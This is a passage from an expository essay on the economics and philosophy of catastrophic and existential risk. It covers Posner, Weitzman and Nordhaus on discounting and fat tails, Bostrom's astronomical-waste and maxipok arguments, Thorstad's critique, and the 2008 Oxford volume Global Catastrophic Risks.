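Parson did not think the four cases belonged in one framework. He thought cost-benefit analysis suited asteroids and climate change, where the main problem is to buy safety at a reasonable price. Bioterrorism was harder because the main remedies restrict research and civil liberties. He noted that Posner dropped cost-benefit analysis at this point and accused civil libertarians of exaggerating the harm from such restrictions. Parson agreed that some restrictions might be justified, but replied that advocates of security had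 not shown that they could be trusted with people's liberties.

This seems too pessimistic about the method. Suppose new surveillance would reduce a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of Posner's $1 quadrillion attack by a tenth. That would be worth $100 billion a year, or about $330 for each American at the time. People could then decide whether to accept the surveillance for that amount. They would disagree, but they would at least know roughly what they would get in return for their privacy.

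Posner does not appear to have answered Parson point by point. He had already moved closer to marginal analysis in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006), where he considered a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century, or 2,500 a year on average. He thought warning systems and public education would probably cost less than the losses they prevented, while moving people away from the coast would usually cost more. Here he was comparing particular measures by what each would achieve, which Parson found missing from the book.

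Posner (2008) added the example of the 2005 New Orleans flood in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, a chapter in the Oxford volume on global catastrophic risks. Engineers had put the flood's probability at 0.33 per cent a year, or almost 10 per cent over thirty years. The example shows that a good estimate is not enough to make a government act.

Cass Sunstein, a colleague of Posner's at Chicago, took a more cautious approach in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). He rejected the strong precautionary principle, which tells governments to avoid any action that might cause serious harm, because precautions can cause such harm too. But he thought a narrower version made sense for catastrophes, in which governments take unlikely disasters as seriously as their expected value requires, count the social upheaval that death tolls leave out, and pay something extra for insurance. When nobody can estimate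 the probabilities, he thought it may be reasonable to guard against the worst outcome, if this is not too expensive and does not create equally bad dangers.

### Discounting the future

Posner's estimate for abrupt warming also depended on how much he discounted future losses. He assumed that the warming would permanently cut the American economy by 20 per cent, or about $2 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, losing $2 trillion a year forever is equivalent to losing $67 trillion today ($2 trillion divided by 0.03). At 1 per cent, it is equivalent to losing $200 trillion today.

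Economists usually give two reasons for discounting. People are impatient, and future people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. A standard formula combines the two:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *r* is the discount rate, *δ* measures impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If *δ* is 1 per cent, *η* is 2 and *g* is 2 per cent, the rate is 5 per cent, and preventing $1 million of damage a century from now is worth about $7,600 today. If *δ* is zero and *η* is 1, the rate is 2 per cent and preventing the same damage is worth about $138,000.

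The *Stern Review*, a British government report of 2006 on the economics of climate change, used values close to the second set, and its call for rapid cuts in emissions depended heavily on them. Many economists thought its discount rate was too low. Its defenders replied that people's welfare should not count less because they are born later. This is an ethical argument about *δ*, and people who accept it can still discount for growth, but growth is a poor reason to discount a catastrophe that would leave future people poorer than those alive now.

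### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman thought the argument over discount rates might be a distraction. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he addressed Posner's problem and argued that the expected loss from some catastrophes may have no upper limit.

His argument depends on the "tail" of a probability distribution, the part that covers extreme outcomes. In a thin-tailed distribution such as the bell curve, extreme outcomes are very rare. Conte and Kelly (2021) note that only 0.13 per cent of outcomes on a bell curve lie more than three standard deviations above the average. In a fat-tailed distribution, the probability falls much more slowly. The following invented figures show the difference this can make:

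| Loss | Probability, thin tail | Expected loss | Probability, fat tail | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 10% | $100 billion | 10% | $100 billion |
| $10 trillion | 0.1% | $10 billion | 2% | $200 billion |
| $100 trillion | 0.001% | $1 billion | 0.4% | $400 billion |
| $1,000 trillion | 0.00001% | $0.1 billion | 0.08% | $800 billion |

An analyst can ignore the worst cases in the thin tail and get almost the same total. But in the fat tail each worse case adds more than the last, so the total keeps growing as cases are added to the table.

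People can't lose more money than they have, so Weitzman looked at how much an extra unit of consumption would be worth to them after a disaster. If *η* is 2, that unit is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of its earlier level, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth.

The fat tail comes from uncertainty about how widely future consumption could vary. If the logarithm of future consumption followed a bell curve of known width, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption would be finite. But economists have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, so they must allow for many possible curves, some very wide. Averaging these curves gives a distribution with a fat tail. More observations make the tail thinner, but never thin enough to make the expected value finite.

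Let *y* be the fall in the logarithm of consumption. For large *y*, the probability shrinks roughly like 1 / *y*^*m*, while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows like *e*^(*ηy*). The exponent *m* rises with the amount of evidence, but an exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the product increases without limit and the expected value is infinite.

Weitzman avoided an actual infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which society would perish, and tying it to *λ*, the value society places on its own survival. Under his dismal theorem, for any finite amount of evidence, the expected value today of one guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit as *λ* increases. The answer therefore depends on *λ* however much data we collect, and nobody knows what *λ* should be.

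For example, Weitzman supposed a 0.5 per cent chance of a disaster that ends all life. If *λ* is 1,000 times yearly consumption per person, society should give up about 83 per cent of its consumption to remove the risk. If *λ* is 100 times consumption, roughly what studies of individual lives suggest, the same formula gives 33 per cent.

Weitzman thought climate change fitted the theorem better than other hazards. He combined 22 studies of climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) and added a rough allowance for methane from thawing soils. This gave a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C, over about two centuries. He called the figures "wildly uncertain". He worried much less about asteroids, because astronomers know a good deal about how often they strike.

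### Nordhaus's answer

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, replied first in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), and more fully in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He objected that Weitzman's theorem assumes an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. A society that valued consumption this way would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid with a one in 10^1,000,000 chance of hitting the Earth. No society behaves like this, and it is hard to see why one should.

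The formula above supports his objection. If *m* is 10 and *η* is 2, the product starts to grow only after consumption falls below 1 per cent of its present level. Most people would be dead by then, so the infinity comes from consumption levels at which the formula no longer describes how people live.

Nordhaus also pointed out that Weitzman's model contains no policies. If the worst outcomes would be equally likely whatever governments did, even an infinite expected loss would give no reason to choose one policy over another. This objection is close to Parson's point about total and marginal effects. It applies to anyone who argues from the size of a disaster alone.

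His evidence about the tail is less convincing. He studied falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and concluded that the theorem would require *η* to be at least 4, about twice the usual estimate. But these were national disasters, such as Liberia's civil war, in a world that could still send aid and buy exports, so they can't show how bad a global collapse would be. Even in this sample, the tail was fatter for the few declines of more than 70 per cent.

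Weitzman answered the first critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He noted that Nordhaus's own climate model valued consumption in the way Nordhaus now objected to. The model also estimated the damage from extreme warming by extending a curve fitted to mild warming, and other equally plausible curves would justify much faster cuts in emissions. Carbon dioxide had stayed between about 180 and 280 parts per million for 800,000 years before industry raised it to 385, so past experience offered little help in choosing a curve.

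### After the dispute

Later work has mostly kept Weitzman's concern about extreme outcomes but dropped his infinite expected value. Any limit on how much an extra unit of consumption can be worth makes the expected value finite, and with some limits a thin-tailed risk can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus concluded that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

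In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that climate sensitivity was very likely between 2 and 5°C. That range makes the extreme values in Weitzman's 22 studies much less plausible, but it does not rule out the slower releases of methane he added. Unlikely outcomes can still account for much of the expected loss from climate change. *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (Quiggin, 2018) attributed around half or more of that loss to outcomes with a probability of 5 per cent or less.

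Posner assessed his four disasters one at a time, which was itself a mistake. Martin and Pindyck (2014) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not always prevent all of them, even if preventing each would be worth its cost on its own. Two hazards that each justified giving up 83 per cent of consumption would together require 166 per cent. Paying to prevent one disaster leaves people poorer and changes how much they would gain from preventing the next. A government therefore has to consider all the hazards together when deciding which to prevent.

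Even so, Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already requires governments to spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. The basic calculation doesn't rely on infinite values or count future generations. At Posner's value of $7 million per American life, cutting the chance of a disaster that would kill all 340 million or so Americans by 1 in 10,000 would be worth about $240 billion.

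## Why should reducing this risk come before other good causes?

Governments may spend too little on preventing catastrophes, but they also spend too little on many other things, such as vaccines for poor countries. To argue that existential risk should come first, Bostrom and several later writers estimated how many people could live in the future if humanity survives. Sagan had made such an estimate in 1983, but the philosophical argument goes back to Derek Parfit of Oxford. He ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone.

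### Parfit's two wars

Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people than between that war and one that kills everyone. Going by deaths alone, they would be right. About 4.8 billion people were alive in 1984, so the first war would have killed about 4.75 billion and the second only 48 million more. But in a passage that Bostrom (2013) quotes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Parfit called the difference between the two wars "very much greater", because the second would also end human history. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If civilization's whole possible history were scaled down to a day, the part so far would take up less than a second.

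The gap is that large only if the survivors of the first war eventually rebuild. Otherwise that war is an existential disaster too.

### The cost of delay

Parfit's billion years referred to life on Earth. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", a short 2003 article in *Utilitas*, considered settling other star systems too. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster would support 10^23 people at once, and each second of delay in settling it would mean the loss of about 10^14 potential lives.

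He got a much larger number by assuming that people will one day run human minds on computers. On one estimate, a star could power 10^42 operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. One star could then support 10^25 minds and the supercluster 10^38, so each second of delay would mean about 10^29 fewer lives.

Bostrom concluded from these figures that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay would waste only a little of the time available, whereas extinction would waste all of it. If people could use the stars for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would waste 1 per cent of the total, which is also the expected loss from one extra percentage point of extinction risk. By the same reasoning, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point. This would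 favour slowing down a dangerous technology, such as advanced AI, whenever the delay made it even slightly safer.

Bostrom wrote that for total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of well-being, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) quotes this line and argues against him.

Delaying a new technology can also increase the risk of extinction. Suppose humanity runs a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction every year until some new technology removes it. Delaying that technology by ten years then adds about one percentage point of risk, which is a million times worse than wasting ten years of starlight. Bostrom's argument gives safety priority over speed, but it doesn't establish whether waiting or going ahead is safer.

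### Maxipok

Bostrom summed up his advice in a rule of thumb he had first proposed in 2002 and named maxipok. It tells people to make an "OK outcome" as likely as they can, and every future without an existential catastrophe counts as OK. He intended it for people who want to help humanity as a whole, and accepted that they also have other moral aims.

Bostrom distinguished maxipok from maximin, the better-known rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Suppose a government can either fund vaccines that cut the risk of extinction from 10 to 9 per cent or give everyone a holiday. Extinction is the worst case under both policies, and if everyone is about to die, the holiday is better. Under maximin, the government should therefore choose the holiday, but under maxipok it should fund the vaccines. Bostrom thought maximin implied that everyone should start partying, because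 nobody can rule out extinction completely.

Maxipok also treats every future without a catastrophe as equally acceptable, whether fairly good or wonderful, and this needs some defence.

### What asteroid defence would buy

Unlike Bostrom's 2003 article, Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) included a budget for reducing a risk. It covered asteroids, the hazard with the best-known odds. Matheny imagined a $20 billion system that would find and deflect dangerous asteroids for a century. He put the chance of an extinction-level impact in that time at one in a million and assumed the system would halve it. He also assumed that if humanity survived, ten billion people would be alive at any time for another 1.6 million years.

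That future contains 1.6 × 10^16 years of life. Multiplying this by the reduction in risk, 5 in 10 million, gives 8 billion expected life-years, at a cost of $2.50 each. Few health programmes have a cost per life-year anywhere near that low.

Matheny's price for the system was reasonable. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* cites a 2010 report that put the cost of finding most large asteroids and testing a way to deflect one at $250 million a year. That comes to $25 billion over a century, which would raise his cost per life-year only to about $3. The result depends far more on his population forecast. If only the six billion or so people then alive counted, with perhaps 40 years left each, the same system would save about 120,000 expected life-years at roughly $170,000 each, more than most health services will pay.

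Matheny added that ordinary valuations of life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defense "even if we expected humanity to become extinct within a generation", as quoted in RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020). That sum makes sense only if it also covers impacts that are smaller and much more frequent than extinction-level ones. One extinction-level impact every 100 million years, killing six billion people, causes an average of 60 deaths a year, a loss of $300 million at $5 million per life.

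RealClearScience also mentions a writer named Walsh, who valued all present and future lives at $150 quintillion and concluded that spending up to $750 trillion a year on asteroids would make economic sense. His calculation, like Posner's rule, leaves out what the money would buy. It also implies a yearly risk of 1 in 200,000, about 500 times Matheny's estimate.

### The numbers of 2013

Bostrom set out the argument most fully in the 2013 paper that also revised his classification of disasters. He assumed that most lives have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it happens or whether the person already exists. He then gave three minimum estimates of how much life an existential catastrophe could prevent:

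| Where people live | Years of life | Lives of 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| On Earth only, a billion at a time for a billion years | 10^18 | 10^16 |
| Throughout the reachable universe, in biological bodies | 10^34 | 10^32 |
| Throughout the reachable universe, mostly as minds on computers | 10^54 | 10^52 |

Using the smallest estimate, 10^16 lives, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10^−8) is worth 100 million lives. Bostrom wrote that even if the largest estimate had only a 1 per cent chance of being right, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives.

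His own figures give a result ten billion times larger. Multiplying 10^52 × 10^−2 × 10^−20 gives 10^30 lives, while a hundred billion times a billion is only 10^20. The error doesn't change his conclusion, which is a little worrying. If an error that large makes no difference, better evidence about the future population will hardly make one either, and the argument depends entirely on whether multiplying these figures is legitimate.

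Saving a billion lives would also change existential risk slightly, for better or worse, and Bostrom thought this side effect almost certainly mattered more than the lives saved. If he was right, judging good deeds only by their direct benefits leaves out most of what matters, but nobody knows how to measure the indirect effects.

### Beckstead's wider version

The same year, Beckstead (2013) defended a broader claim in his Rutgers University dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. He argued that what matters most in expectation is the general path along which humanity's descendants develop over "millions, billions, and trillions of years". He thought some present actions could change that path by more than a ridiculously small amount, and he counted making the future one millionth better as more than that.

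Beckstead distinguished three benefits of a good deed. Curing a child's blindness directly gives the child a better life. It may also make the economy grow slightly sooner, which moves the world faster along the path it was already on. Edison's work on the light bulb had this second kind of benefit, since light bulbs would have arrived without him. Occasionally an action changes the path itself, as Beckstead thought the framing of the US Constitution did.

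Preventing extinction would be an extreme change of path, but Beckstead thought smaller changes might matter as much. If teaching children slightly better values improved the whole future by 1 per cent, it would be worth as much as removing a 1 per cent risk of losing that future. So he advised people to focus on changes of path in general, not only on existential risk. He also came to give lower priority to suffering on factory farms, which he had cared about a great deal, because he doubted that reducing it would affect the far future.

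Bostrom called his arguments "highly speculative." Greaves and MacAskill later argued in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that a similar conclusion follows from a wide range of moral views, not only Bostrom's utilitarianism.

### The argument in six premises

Bostrom's case for putting existential risk first comes to this:

1. If humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, vastly more people could live in the future than are alive now.
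2. It would be good for those people to exist, so it is a great loss if they never do.
3. Their lives matter as much as present ones, however distant they are in time.
4. People can lower the risk now, and humanity will then have a good chance of lasting a very long time.
5. People should choose the action with the highest expected value, even when its chance of success is tiny.
6. Nothing else people can do now would raise the expected value of the future as much.

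The first premise is only about what is possible, and few people dispute it. The other five are all open to serious objections.

### People who may never exist

Many people think it is good to make people happy but not to make extra happy people. "Astronomical Waste" considers someone who holds this view and does not expect anyone now alive to live long enough to benefit from the resources of space. For that person, the loss from extinction would be about 40 years of life for each of six billion people. Bostrom thought this would make preventing extinction very important, in the same range as tackling world poverty, hunger and disease, but would not make it dominate all other causes. Counting only people now alive also raises the cost of Matheny's asteroid system from $2.50 to $170,000 per life-year, which makes it a doubtful purchase instead of a bargain.

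In 1984, Parfit had described an awkward consequence of leaving possible people out. Suppose a government buries waste that will poison people in 300 years. The policy also changes who meets and marries whom, so none of the victims would have existed without it. If we count only people who will exist either way, the government has done nothing bad. Beckstead devoted a chapter to such views and concluded that they face extreme difficulties.

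In *What does the future ask of us?*, Mogensen describes a middle position that many people accept, an asymmetry in which an extra happy life makes the world neither better nor worse, but an extra miserable one makes it worse. The far future can still matter enormously on this view, because some of the people in it may be miserable. But the view gives no reason to want future people to be born, and taken alone, it counts the prevention of their misery in favour of extinction. Somebody who holds it should therefore try to improve the future rather than prevent extinction.

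It would be a mistake to treat this dispute as settled.

### Distant people

The third premise has more support among philosophers. If people discounted the value of lives at 1 per cent a year, one life today would count as much as about 440 million lives 2,000 years from now, which is hard to believe. Economists also discount because they expect future people to be richer, but that reason applies to the value of extra money, not to whether people live at all.

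A third kind of discounting, which is harder to dismiss, gives future people less weight only because they may never be born. The *Stern Review* allowed for a 0.1 per cent chance each year that humanity would die out, which Bostrom notes amounts to 9.5 per cent a century. If the risk stays at that level, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years rather than a billion.

### Safe for how long?

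Bostrom and others tend to believe both that existential risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second.

In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

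*V* = *v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

If *r* is 20 per cent per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life on average. Suppose people halve the risk in this century, from 20 to 10 per cent, but cannot change later risks. Surviving this century is worth five centuries on average, counting this one, so raising the probability of survival from 80 to 90 per cent gains 0.1 × 5, or half a century.

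| Risk in every century | Centuries gained by surviving this one | Gain from halving this century's risk | Gain from cutting it by 0.1 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 0.5 centuries | 0.005 centuries |
| 2% | 50 | 0.5 centuries | 0.05 centuries |
| 0.2% | 500 | 0.5 centuries | 0.5 centuries |

Halving this century's risk is worth the same in every row, but a cut of fixed size is worth 100 times less when the risk is 20 per cent than when it is 0.2 per cent. Even removing this century's risk completely would gain only one century's worth of value, which is a great deal of good but far less than 10^16 lives.

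Thorstad then tried assumptions that favour the other side. If later centuries are better, so that value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth less than five present centuries when *r* is 20 per cent, but 495 when *r* is 2 per cent. If, instead, people could somehow cut the risk by a tenth in every century forever, starting from 20 per cent, they would gain the value of five-ninths of a present century.

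The argument still works if we assume that the risk will fall to almost nothing once humanity gets through its current period of danger. Carl Sagan called such a period a "time of perils", in which a civilization has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. Bostrom similarly compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which cannot stay where it is but could travel safely for a very long time once it reaches space.

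Thorstad calculated what a one-tenth cut in this century's risk would be worth if the risk were 20 per cent a century during the time of perils and much lower afterwards:

| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 centuries | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 centuries | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The case for putting this risk first requires the danger to end soon and almost completely. Thorstad argues that somebody with a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend should do a great deal to survive, but somebody who faces the same odds every day for a year will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

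Thorstad doubts that the danger will end this way. People who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and there will be more of it. Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds their accounts short on detail. He points out that several countries already have at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so a world government would multiply the number of people their leaders care about by 20 at most. The risk would have to fall by a much larger factor.

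Leopold Aschenbrenner offered a more exact argument in 2020, using a model of economic growth. As people get richer, extra consumption means less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available. He objects that the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas the danger from engineered viruses comes from technology, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the time of perils.

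These doubts make a short time of perils less likely but not impossible, and the blogger Bentham's Bulldog used this point in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. Suppose the perils last two centuries and the later risk is one in a million per century. Thorstad's one-tenth cut is then worth about 16,000 centuries, and if there is only a 1 per cent chance of such a future, it is still worth about 160. Thorstad calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit" in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*.

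The reply's arithmetic is correct, but it changes the argument, because nearly all the value of preventing a disaster then comes from an optimistic scenario that the person making the argument may think is 99 per cent likely to be false. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán has since extended the model with more realistic patterns of risk and growth to find out which assumptions make reducing the risk a global priority.

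### Tiny chances of vast value

Bostrom himself gave the best-known warning about the fifth premise. In "Pascal's Mugging", a dialogue he published in 2009, a man stops Blaise Pascal in an alley and asks for his wallet. The man has no weapon, so he promises to return the next day with far more money than it holds. Pascal doubts the promise, and his doubt grows with the sum.

In the exchange that *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* reproduces, the mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that this is true and that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The ten livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal would give up one happy day for an expected gain of 100, and he can find no flaw in the mathematics.

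He could justify keeping his wallet if his doubts always grew as fast as the mugger's promises, but he would need some reason to think they should. He could also say that a different stranger might reward him just as richly for keeping it, so the two remote chances cancel out. This reply works against muggers but is less useful against the argument for asteroid defence, because there is good evidence that finding asteroids makes a collision less likely and hardly any that it makes one more likely.

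Beckstead showed how hard it is to reject such gambles altogether. Suppose you can save a million lives for certain. Somebody offers to multiply the number of lives by ten if you accept a 1 per cent smaller chance of saving any. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one on the same terms. After 2,000 trades, you have exchanged the certainty of saving a million lives for a 1 in 540 million chance of saving an unimaginably large number. To avoid this, you have to refuse at least one trade that offers ten times as many lives at almost the same odds.

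Beckstead had no solution. He recommended continuing to use inconsistent principles "tastefully" until somebody finds better ones, which is unsatisfying but probably what most people already do. Bostrom also admitted in a note to his 2013 paper that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems.

How much this matters depends on the case. If a worldwide programme could cut the risk of a deadly pandemic from 3 per cent to 2, its supporters would not be relying on tiny probabilities, even though each taxpayer's share of the effect would be minute. But Bostrom's example of cutting risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point has the same structure as the mugging. Someone who rejects that example can still accept most of the practical case for reducing existential risk, without believing that it outweighs every other good cause by an astronomical factor.

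### Is survival enough?

Beckstead's doubt about the sixth premise has recently become a subject of debate. In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do the most good they can, held a debate on whether to reduce the risk of extinction or improve the futures in which humanity survives. Tremlett (2025) invited readers to question the guests in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. That August, MacAskill (2025) argued in *Better Futures* that a future without any catastrophe could still fall far short of what is possible.

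MacAskill and Assadi used this to argue directly against maxipok. They imagine that terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with engineered germs, and that a strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian rule and make the whole future 5 per cent worse. If a free future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Someone following maxipok would still choose the world government, because they would consider only the 1 per cent risk and ignore the 5 per cent loss.

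The rule would still work if every future were either very good or nearly worthless, since all that would matter is reaching a very good one. Bostrom had suggested that any sufficiently good civilization might gradually approach the best possible course. MacAskill and Assadi offer the counterexample of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid finding out.

They consider two other ways to defend the idea. Perhaps there is a limit to how good a future can be, and 100 billion happy people would come close to it. But misery does not seem to have a similar limit, so a small chance of a future full of suffering could outweigh everything good and make extinction look attractive. Or perhaps the best use of resources is thousands of times better than any ordinary use, so every other future is worth almost nothing. They are undecided about this, but note that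 different groups might divide up space and only some might choose the best use. The future could then have any value between almost nothing and the best possible.

Small improvements must also last if they are to matter as much as survival. MacAskill and Assadi think some values or institutions are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. For example, an AI system that enforced a constitution could copy itself and check each copy against the original. Whoever first settled a star system might be able to defend it indefinitely. MacAskill and Assadi recommend working on any event that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent, including decisions about the legal rights of digital minds and the division of space.

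Readers of *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi's summary on the forum, defended the rule. One objected that a rule of thumb cannot be false, only more or less useful than another, and that MacAskill and Assadi had not shown that people who followed their advice would do better. This reader also suggested that most permanent mistakes would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been, and so would already count as existential catastrophes. Another reader thought that if a huge number of groups settled space, their differences would average out and survival would be the main thing anyone could influence.

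The most practical defence of Maxipok in these replies was that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that could end the world, but are very unlikely to agree on which values to make permanent. This is a real advantage as long as the measures that reduce the risk do little else. Maxipok is a poor guide to worldwide surveillance or a permanent world government, where greater safety may mean a worse society for as long as humanity lasts.

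## What did the 2008 Oxford conference and book add?

Philosophers had made most of the case for putting existential risk first, while specialists in volcanoes, influenza or nuclear weapons mostly studied only their own hazards. In July 2008 a book and a conference brought many of these specialists together. Bostrom now directed the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford University research group that hosted the conference. He edited the book with Milan Ćirković, an astronomer from Belgrade. Oxford University Press published it, and Rees wrote the foreword.

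### A wider class of disaster

In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and Ćirković defined their subject loosely, as any risk that might "inflict serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". An earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would not qualify, but a flu pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would, even if it did not reach some part of the world. They did not set a threshold between these figures.

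By this test, global catastrophes have happened many times. The editors listed the Black Death, the two world wars, the Spanish flu of 1918 and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, among others. Researchers can therefore study global catastrophes using records of past plagues and wars, whereas existential disasters have no past cases.

The editors also extended Bostrom's 2002 grid. They added a row for harms to all future generations and a column for harms too small to notice. Global catastrophic risks fill the four cells that are at least global in scope and at least "endurable" in intensity. Existential risks fill the worst of these four cells.

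The definition covers ongoing harms as well as risks. Infectious disease was killing about 15 million people a year and heart disease about 18 million, so both could count as catastrophes. Bostrom and Ćirković saw this and thought it would be perverse if the study of possible catastrophes drew attention away from actual ones.

The book's editors also joked that it might look as ill-conceived as a book on gardening, matrix algebra and the history of Byzantium, because its subjects seemed unrelated. They answered, in part, that some of the hazards do harm in the same way. A large asteroid, a giant eruption and a nuclear war would each put soot or dust into the atmosphere and cool the planet, so a food reserve would help against all three.

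| Part of the book | Subjects of the chapters |
|---|---|
| Background | The far future of the universe; evolution; beliefs about the end of the world; cognitive biases; observation selection effects; systems analysis; insurance; public policy |
| Risks from nature | Giant eruptions; comets and asteroids; exploding stars and other radiation from space |
| Risks from unintended consequences | Climate change; pandemics; artificial intelligence; physics experiments; social collapse |
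| Risks from hostile acts | Nuclear war; nuclear terrorism; biological weapons; nanotechnology; totalitarianism |

The editors called these divisions a convenience. An earthquake is natural, for example, but the number of deaths depends largely on where and how people build.

### From craters to imagined machines

Michael Rampino's chapter on giant eruptions used evidence preserved in rock. The Toba eruption in Indonesia may have cooled the land by 5 to 15°C. By some estimates, the human population afterwards was about 4,000, including about 500 women able to have children. Rampino thought eruptions of this kind happen at least once every 50,000 years. They might shorten growing seasons for several years, but the world's grain stocks would last only about two months.

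The link between Toba and the fall in population now looks weaker. In 2018 archaeologists reported finding microscopic glass from the eruption at two sites on the South African coast, where people seem to have lived through it without any decline.

William Napier, who wrote on comets and asteroids, had the best data, from craters, telescope surveys and calculations of orbits. But specialists disagreed even on this subject. According to the conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), David Morrison reported that astronomers had already found more than 80 per cent of the most dangerous asteroids. Napier warned that 30 years of observation might have missed rare, large comets, which can break up and leave trails of dust. He thought the Earth met one such trail every 2,600 to 2,800 years, and that passing through the debris of a large comet could bring down civilization.

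The damage from a nuclear war was much better understood than its probability. Joseph Cirincione cited studies estimating that an all-out war would kill 105 to 230 million Americans and 28 to 56 million Russians, not counting deaths from famine or economic collapse. His only evidence for the probability was close calls, such as one in 1995, when Russian officers mistook a Norwegian weather rocket for an American missile. He described the risk of global war as small but "not zero".

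The chapter on nuclear terrorism, by Gary Ackerman and William Potter, included a testable forecast. Graham Allison, a well-known writer on the subject, had offered to bet at odds of 51 to 49 that terrorists would carry out a nuclear strike within ten years unless governments took radical new steps. Other experts thought the risk was much lower, though apparently nobody took the bet. No such strike has happened, but this counts only slightly against Allison's judgement because he had put the chance at barely more than half.

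Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder wrote about molecular nanotechnology, which did not exist. They argued that if desktop factories could build weapons cheaply, a great many people, companies and states might become able to destroy everyone unprotected. They added, "The likelihood of at least one powerful actor being insane is not small." This is Rees's argument about small groups, with a hypothetical machine in place of a virus. The argument is valid if such a machine is possible, but the chapter's evidence could not show that it was.

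Bostrom and Ćirković defended the mixture, arguing that it would be "misplaced scientism" to study only measurable risks, because that would leave out many of the largest. They conceded that their choice of topics leaned towards smaller risks with more science behind them, and warned readers not to judge the seriousness of a danger by the length of its chapter.

### Yudkowsky on biased judgement

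Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote two chapters, one on AI and one on the mistakes people make when they think about catastrophes. For the chapter on mistakes he collected experiments from psychology, including these:

| Bias | What researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Availability: judging a risk by how easily examples come to mind | Asked people how many deaths various causes produce | People thought accidents killed as many as disease, which really killed about 16 times as many |
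| Hindsight: seeing past events as more predictable than they were | Asked two groups whether a city had been negligent about a possible flood | 57% said yes if they knew the flood had happened, 24% if they did not |
| Conjunction fallacy: finding a detailed story likelier than a simple one | Asked forecasters about a break in US–Soviet relations, with or without a Soviet invasion of Poland | The version with the invasion got the higher probability |
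| Anchoring: staying too close to a number one has just seen | Spun a wheel that stopped at 15 or 65, then asked what percentage of the UN's members were African countries | The median guesses were 25 and 45 |
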